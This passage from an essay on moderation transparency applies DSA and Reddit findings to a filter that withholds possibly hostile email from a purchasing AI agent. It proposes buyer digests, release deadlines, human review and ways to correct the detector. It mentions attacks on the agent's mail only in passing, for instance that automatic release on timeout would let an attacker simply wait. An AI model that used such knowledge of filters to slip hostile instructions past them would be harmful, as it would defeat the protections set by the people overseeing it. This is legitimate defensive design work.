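Platforms have reasonable arguments for removing some posts silently. One is that explanations help abusers. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, a study of 32 million Reddit posts quoted in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*, found that explanations often teach users a community's norms. That helps newcomers who broke a rule by accident, but also people who want to stay just inside the rules. Another is that a persistent abuser who isn't told about a removal may keep making posts that nobody sees instead of opening a new account.

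But removing posts without notice probably misleads honest users more than abusers. Someone who runs many accounts has the means and motive to check whether a post is visible, while 41.8% of the people in the Reddit survey hadn't noticed that their post was gone. A platform can also say which rule a post broke without revealing how its classifier detects violations. Article 17 requires reasons only as specific as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances".

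The second argument against notice and appeal is their cost. Maynard counted 45.3 million complaints, or about 250,000 a day, and some come from people who know they broke the rules. The DSA allows platforms to suspend people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded complaints. Automated notices also cost little, and authors in the Reddit survey didn't rate them significantly worse than human ones. Reviewing complaints costs more, but platforms reversed so many of their decisions that a good share of this expense came from their own mistakes.

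A company that puts a filter in front of an agent has an easier choice because it can send notices to the buyer instead of the sender. The volume is also much smaller. In the earlier example, the filter withheld about 13 items a month at a threshold of 0.99.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The DSA probably doesn't apply to the manufacturer's filter. Its duty to give reasons covers services that store information at a user's request, and the supplier hasn't asked the manufacturer to host anything. The Act is still a useful model, but some of its assumptions don't hold for an agent's mail.

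On a platform, the author knows what the post contained, wants it restored and, under article 17, receives the notice. In the supplier case, the knowledge and the motive to appeal belong to different people. The supplier knows about the deadline but may not know about the filter, and can easily mistake silence for a lack of interest. The supplier may not want to complain anyway, since another customer will buy the parts. The buyer would want the message but doesn't know it exists.

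The agent only reads messages, so it can't judge whether one it hasn't read should be released. The buyer therefore has to request its release, often knowing only who sent the message and when.

Delay also does more harm in purchasing than in content moderation. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision. One photographer challenged Facebook's removal of a picture in December 2025, and Meta restored it the following March. A photograph may still be worth publishing after three months, but a request to confirm by Friday is useless after that day. The Santa Clara Principles suggest faster appeals for time-sensitive content, such as political posts during an election. Much purchasing mail is time-sensitive, so the fast procedure has to be the normal one.

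### Digests, requests and deadlines

A workable scheme starts with a digest, a regular list of what the filter withheld from the buyer's agent. Its frequency matters more than its detail. If messages arrive evenly through the week and the digest is weekly, a message with a three-day deadline has a 57% chance of expiring before the buyer learns of it. A daily digest leaves the buyer at least two of the three days to respond.

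The digest should list suppliers with open orders first. Like the notice to the agent, it should contain no text written by the sender. Each entry needs a link to the original if the buyer can safely open it, or a button to request its release if it is quarantined. The buyer should be able to add a sentence of context, such as "We are expecting a delivery date from this supplier."

The manufacturer might begin with these deadlines, in working time:

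| Withheld message | When the buyer learns of it | Time to decide on a request | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From a supplier with an open order** | At once | Two hours | A deputy takes over, and the buyer phones the supplier |
| **From another known supplier** | In the daily digest | One day | A deputy takes over |
| **From an unknown sender** | In the daily digest | Five days | The message stays withheld, with a reminder before it expires |

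Appeals Centre Europe can rule for the user when a platform fails to supply the content within 30 days. A filter shouldn't copy this rule by automatically releasing messages when a deadline passes, because an attacker would only have to wait. Another person should review the message instead.

The reviewer reads the original and decides whether to release it to the buyer, release it to both the buyer and the agent, or keep it withheld. Releasing a short business email to the buyer is usually enough, since the buyer can then instruct the agent. The reviewer should record the reason and confirm that the message arrived.

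Suppliers also need a way to start a review, because they may be the first to notice a problem, but their request alone should never release a message. If the reviewer needs to check who sent the message, the buyer can call the phone number already on file, not one given in the suspicious email.

### Correcting the detector

Releasing one message doesn't stop the filter from withholding the next one like it. After a confirmed mistake, the administrator should:

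1. Search the filter's log for similar messages and review them without waiting for requests.
2. Add the message to the set of harmless mail used for testing.
3. Report the error to the vendor or make a narrow exception, with an end date.
4. Check that the detector still catches known attacks before the change takes effect.

The first step matters most after a technical fault. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during a very brief period in late 2025. If the manufacturer's filter had a similar fault, the administrator should recheck every message the filter withheld during that time. A daily count of withheld messages would help reveal such a jump, which a quarterly average could hide.

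Correcting a filter only on request favours the people who complain. Suppose the filter wrongly withholds 20 messages from large suppliers and 20 from small ones. The large suppliers have account managers who follow up on ten of theirs, while the small ones follow up on one. An administrator who counts complaints will conclude that the filter treats large suppliers ten times as badly, and may add exceptions only for them, so the filter will keep withholding small suppliers' messages. The administrator should also use mistakes found in the auditor's random sample, which doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

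The company should report the sample's error rate alongside the number of release requests, the share granted and the share of messages released before their deadlines. A month without requests may mean that the filter made no mistakes or that nobody reads the digest. The administrator can check by occasionally quarantining a harmless test message under the name of a supplier with an open order and seeing whether the buyer requests its release within two hours.
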